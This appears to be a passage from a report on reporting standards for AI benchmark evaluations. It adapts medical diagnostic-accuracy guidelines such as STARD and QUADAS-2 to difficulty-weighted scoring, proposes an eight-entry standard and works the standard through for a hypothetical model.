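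| Alternative diagnoses in people without the disease | For a harm classifier, how many of the harmless messages look harmful |
| How researchers handled unclear results | How the evaluator counted refusals, timeouts and answers that nobody could mark |

How a study recruits patients can make a large difference to its results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. In a study that recruited every eligible patient in turn, scans by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not recruit this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%, but they may have left out complex cases, patients who were hard to scan, or ambiguous results.

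Unclear results matter because they tend to come from difficult cases. The same article describes a meta-analysis of heart scans in which some images were unreadable. Counting those as errors gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling them gave 0.96 to 0.99. An AI evaluator faces the same choice when a model times out. If 20 of Model A's 60 failures on hard benchmark items were timeouts, dropping those 20 items would raise accuracy on hard items from 40% to 50%, and the estimate for the company's work from 63.2% to 69.2%.

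STARD requires authors to describe the severity of disease among their patients, but to report accuracy by subgroup only if they analysed it. A reader who wants to reweight a result may therefore have only the severity mix, which is not enough. In studies of two different tests, 80% of the patients with the disease could be severe cases, and the tests could still differ in their accuracy on severe and mild cases.

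| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Sensitivity in the study | Sensitivity in a clinic with 30% severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 95% | 60% | 88% | 70.5% |
| Test 2 | 90% | 80% | 88% | 83.0% |

A reader who knows only the difficulty mix and the overall accuracy of 88% cannot tell these tests apart. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how accuracy varies between subgroups, centres and the people who interpret the results.

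### How reviewers judge patient selection

Authors use STARD to write up a study. Reviewers who combine many studies use a different tool, QUADAS-2, to judge how far to trust each one. *QUADAS-2*, by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, revises a 2003 version of the tool and divides it into four parts, which cover patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study.

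Wright (2015), in *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies*, reproduces the form. Reviewers first write down their own question, including the patients, the setting and the intended use of the test. For patient selection, they then answer yes, no or unclear to three questions:

- Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample of patients?
- Did it avoid a case-control design?
- Did it avoid inappropriate exclusions?

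They use the answers to rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They then separately rate applicability, meaning whether the patients match the question they wrote down at the start. A well-run hospital study could therefore have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability for a family doctor.

The same questions apply to a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam is not a random sample of anything people ask, so the answer to the first is no. The answer to the third depends on the benchmark's purpose, since excluding questions that models could solve is suitable for ranking models but not for predicting their accuracy in deployment.

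QUADAS-2 assessments often find weaknesses in how studies selected patients. *Non-coding RNAs as diagnostic biomarkers for preeclampsia* rated 39 of its 40 studies at high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, mainly because of case-control designs and non-consecutive recruitment. *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound for dysphagia in neurological disorders including stroke*, a review of tests for swallowing problems, found that all eight of its studies used a case-control design and left out patients who were difficult to diagnose.

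But both reviews are meta-analyses, and readers can tell from a poor rating only that the pooled figure may be too high, not by how much. The reviewers would need accuracy by severity from the original studies to correct that figure.

### What STARD-AI adds

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the STARD checklist to medical tests that use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI keeps STARD's core principles and adds recommendations on data sources, data labelling and preparation, algorithm development, performance on outside data, and fairness.

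If three radiologists label each scan and the researchers keep only the scans on which all three agree, they remove many borderline cases. A reader who knows the labelling procedure can see that the remaining scans are probably easier than those in a hospital.

According to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, the extra items in STARD-AI make it longer, which may discourage people from using it, and it lacks detailed instructions for authors. STARD-AI also covers only diagnostic accuracy, so it does not apply to benchmarks of programming tasks or legal questions.

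### Did the medical rules work?

Reporting improved slowly after the first version of STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2) and describe the situation as still far from optimal.

Two radiology journals allow a rough comparison between requiring the STARD checklist and recommending it. *Radiology* made it mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, scored 66 of its studies on a 29-item version of the list and found that those from 2019 reported 2.2 more items than those from 2015. *European Radiology* began recommending the checklist in 2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, scored 114 studies there and found a gain of 1.2 items, from 15.1 to 16.3.

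The items most relevant to spectrum bias changed by very different amounts. The last row of the table comes from *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* (Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues, 2020), which examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound.

| Studies | How researchers sampled patients | Severity of disease | Alternative diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
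| *Radiology*, 2015 | 56% | 90% | 59% |
| *Radiology*, 2019 (mandatory) | 93% | 85% | 74% |
| *European Radiology*, 2015 | 45% | 93% | 76% |
| *European Radiology*, 2019 (encouraged) | 54% | 86% | 67% |
| Bedside ultrasound, 2016–2019 | 55% | 85% | 54% |

The rise from 56% to 93% in *Radiology* is too large to be due to chance, and *European Radiology* had no comparable rise. This is fairly good evidence that a requirement works better than encouragement, although the journals may have differed in other ways. The rise in alternative diagnoses is less certain because there were only 39 and 27 studies in the two years, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 38.

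Most studies already described severity, so the rule had little to improve. Fewer described the alternative diagnoses of people without the disease, although specificity depends on them. The descriptions may also vary in quality. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* notes that researchers usually publish accuracy figures without precisely describing how their patients' values were distributed. A sentence on severity may satisfy the checklist without giving the share of patients at each severity level, which readers need for reweighting.

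Vague items also produce unreliable scores. Reviewers of studies in *Radiology* and of bedside ultrasound studies found that every study reported the intended use and clinical role of its test. In *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma*, a senior reviewer found the same item adequately reported in only 10 of 106 studies, and agreement between reviewers was 63%. So large a difference suggests that the reviewers had different standards for what counts as stating a use, though glaucoma researchers may also be less thorough.

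Published details help only if people use them. Of the 92 systematic reviews behind the 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies, 14 explicitly discussed spectrum bias or spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, and 7 compared results by prevalence.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate scores and a lack of access to the underlying results limit what people can learn about AI systems. They wanted researchers to break results down by kind of case and to release the result for every test item. Their co-author Melanie Mitchell cautions in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that changing publication practices cannot do everything, because so much AI development happens in industry.

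*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing item-level results in a standard format. The researchers built an archive, OpenEval, with 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks. That is an average of about 65 responses per item, enough to separate items that nearly every model solves from items that nearly every model fails. A buyer could use such data to sort a benchmark's items by difficulty, even if its makers never published a difficulty mix.

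Raman and colleagues analyzed a healthcare trial and separated the effect of benchmark format from the effect of users' decisions. They also propose a document called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designer fills in one half once, and anyone who wants to deploy a model fills in the other half, noting which of the designer's answers also hold for the planned use. In their example, seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience wrote and reviewed the benchmark's questions, but patients would write their own in deployment.

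The card also covers the intended use, whether each item contains all the information needed, whether the conversation has one turn or several, who makes the final decision, and which outcome the benchmark measures. It does not cover the difficulty mix. A benchmark could match a company's work on every line of the card, and Model A's accuracy could still fall by 23 points because the company's tasks are harder. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards.

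Governments have also begun to publish guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) referred evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 for the special problems of testing agents. The Singapore document excludes how to build an evaluation and interpret its results, the two stages at which the difficulty mix matters most.

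*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED's Canadian contribution to the same international series, recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Someone who wants to predict accuracy in a particular use needs that information to include the difficulty mix.

| Proposal or rule | Applies to | Requires a difficulty mix? |
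|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Studies of medical tests | Yes, as severity and alternative diagnoses |
| Burnell and colleagues | AI research papers | No, but results by item would help readers work one out |
| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | AI benchmarks | No, but results by item would help readers work one out |
| BenchmarkCards | Health benchmarks | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | No, since its practices are voluntary |

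### A standard in eight entries

A short standard could combine the medical rules with the information needed to reweight results. Proposals marked "new" in the table are based on the arithmetic of reweighting, not on an existing reporting rule.

| Entry | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | The tasks, the users and what happens to the output | STARD, BenchmarkCards |
| 2. Source of items | Where the items came from, which ones the designers removed, and whether models had to fail an item for it to qualify | STARD; the question about model failure is new |
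| 3. Difficulty scale | What it measures, who or what calibrated it, and when the evaluator chose it | New |
| 4. Items per stratum | The number of items at each level, including refusals and timeouts | Adapted from STARD |
| 5. Accuracy per stratum | Accuracy at each level, with a 95% confidence interval | STARD for the interval, Burnell and colleagues for the breakdown |
| 6. Target mix | The share of real tasks at each level, the source of those shares, and the reweighted score | New |
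| 7. Gaps | Levels without items, and claims that the results do not support | STARD for limitations; the rule on empty strata is new |
| 8. Results by item | Right or wrong for each item, with its stratum | Burnell and colleagues |

Some developers already publish parts of this. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, describes its filter in detail, so entry 2 would take a few minutes to write.

The disagreement over the glaucoma studies suggests that the first entry needs to be specific. "For business use" is too vague because it does not identify a set of tasks whose difficulty someone could measure.

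### The entries for Model A

Suppose the company wants Model A to check invoices against contracts. The model and the details of the work are invented, but the accuracy figures come from earlier examples.

| Entry | Model A |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Checking one company's invoices against its contracts; staff review the output and correct errors |
| 2. Source of items | Accountants wrote 520 items and removed 20 ambiguous ones; they did not use model results to select any |
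| 3. Difficulty scale | Time a trained employee needs; easy is up to 30 minutes and hard is 30 minutes to 4 hours; chosen before testing |
| 4. Items per stratum | 400 easy, 100 hard; timeouts count as failures |
| 5. Accuracy per stratum | Easy 98% (96% to 99%); hard 40% (31% to 50%) |
| 6. Target mix | 40% easy, 60% hard, from 200 randomly chosen tasks; benchmark score 86.4%, reweighted score 63.2% (56% to 70%) |
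| 7. Gaps | No items longer than 4 hours; no claim about such tasks or about other companies' work |
| 8. Results by item | A file with 500 rows, giving each item's number, stratum and result |

A leaderboard would show the first score in entry 6. A manager who read the whole table would also know that nearly all the mistakes will be in the longer tasks.

Entry 7 would be a serious warning if the company had many tasks longer than four hours. The company's sample of 200 tasks contained none, so it can be 95% confident that such tasks make up less than about 1.5% of its work. Even if Model A failed all of them, its expected accuracy would fall by only about 0.9 points. A sample of 20 tasks with no long ones would have been much weaker evidence, because long tasks could still have made up as much as 14% of the work.

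If the company later checks a sample of Model A's real work, it should add the result to entry 6 and keep the old estimate beside it, so readers can see the residual gap.

### Choosing a scale that flatters the model

A developer who wanted to hide a weakness on hard tasks could choose a difficulty scale that doesn't reveal it. Suppose Model A's developer sorts the same 500 items into the two strata using difficulty labels that have little to do with which items the model is likely to get wrong. The model still makes the same 68 mistakes, but they are spread differently over the strata.

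| Scale | Mistakes on easy items | Mistakes on hard items | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | 8 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 98% | 40% | 63.2% |
| Uninformative labels | 48 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 88% | 80% | 83.2% |

If the company's work is 40% easy and 60% hard on either scale, the model's reweighted score is 20 points higher on the second scale, although every individual result is the same.

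Choosing the scale before the test makes this harder, so entry 3 includes when the evaluator chose it. An evaluator who tried several scales should say how many and report the reweighted score on each. Evaluators also shouldn't look at the results and then pick the scale on which the model's accuracy falls most steeply, because some scale will always appear, by chance, to separate successes from failures.

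Experience in medicine suggests that a voluntary declaration will not be enough. The STARD 2015 checklist includes a registration number, which lets readers check a study against its original plan. Only 5 of the 27 studies in *Radiology* in 2019 gave one, even though the checklist was mandatory there, and none of the 72 in *European Radiology* did. A buyer who receives a nearly flat accuracy curve should therefore test the model on some long or otherwise difficult tasks before relying on it.

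### What the grading costs

Whether grading items and tasks takes too long depends on how precisely evaluators grade them. If a trained employee needs three minutes to estimate how long each item or task would take, the 500 benchmark items require 25 hours and the company's 200 tasks another 10. Timing a real attempt at every benchmark item would take about 300 hours if easy items take 15 minutes on average and hard ones two hours.

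A compromise is to estimate all the times and measure a few. Timing 40 easy and 10 hard items chosen at random would take about 30 hours and show how often the estimates put an item in the wrong stratum. METR likewise combined timed attempts with expert estimates.

The benchmark's makers need to grade its items for difficulty only once, and every buyer can then use the same strata. Raman and colleagues answer the cost objection similarly, arguing that testing assumptions about a benchmark's format takes only a few samples from the deployment setting and that most of the cost is upfront.

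The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend for estimating accuracy also estimate the difficulty of each benchmark item from results the evaluator already has, which can reduce the work of rating the benchmark. But they can't estimate the difficulty of the company's tasks unless someone has run AI systems on those tasks and marked the answers. The time a person needs to complete a task is a more practical scale for comparing the two sets, because an employee can estimate it for a task that nobody has solved yet.

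### One model, many uses

A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies cannot know all their target mixes. It can still complete entries 2 to 5, entry 8, and the part of entry 7 about difficulty levels that have no items. Each buyer then adds its intended use and target mix.

A buyer can calculate the accuracy to expect from its own share of easy tasks. For Model A, expected accuracy in per cent is 40 + 58e, where e is that share, so a firm with 25% easy tasks can expect 54.5%. The developer could also publish reweighted scores for a few common uses, provided it states the mix behind each one. Publishing a score for only the most favourable mix would recreate the problem with the original score.

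Reweighting benchmark results will not be enough for some organisations. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A custom evaluation costs more than reweighting, but it can include the organisation's own kinds of task, so it also measures differences that a difficulty scale misses. Reweighting is a reasonable first step for a buyer still choosing between ten models.

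### Private logs and secret test items

The best source for a target mix is a record of real requests, but these may contain medical details, trade secrets or private conversations. Entry 6 does not require anyone to publish them. Employees who already have access can grade the sample, and the company can release only the share of tasks in each stratum and the number of tasks that share is based on. The company can combine a stratum of only two or three tasks with the next one to avoid identifying individual cases.

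Privacy makes the target mix harder to verify. A vendor that wants a high score might grade too many tasks as easy. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check for this by regrading a random 50 of the 200 tasks. If 5 of those 50 had been graded easy but were hard, the share of hard tasks would be about 70% instead of 60%, and the vendor's reweighted score would be almost 6 points too high.

Entry 8 raises the opposite concern, that publishing a benchmark's questions and answers lets them leak into training data. Some evaluators now keep test data secret for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that process images and text.

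A report can publish the result for each item while keeping the items themselves secret. The file for Model A lists each item's number, stratum and result, which is enough to recalculate the accuracy curve, compare two models item by item, and check the confidence intervals. Adding each item's length, subject and whether it includes an image would also let readers test some other difficulty scales. Item numbers must stay the same between versions of the benchmark, or readers will compare different questions by mistake.

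Without the items' text, outsiders can't check whether the difficulty labels or answer keys are right. The benchmark's makers could publish a random tenth of the items after each round of testing and replace them with new ones of similar difficulty. For Model A's benchmark, that would be about 40 easy items and 10 hard ones. Fifty items would be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the chance that none of the 50 was mislabelled would be only about 0.5%.
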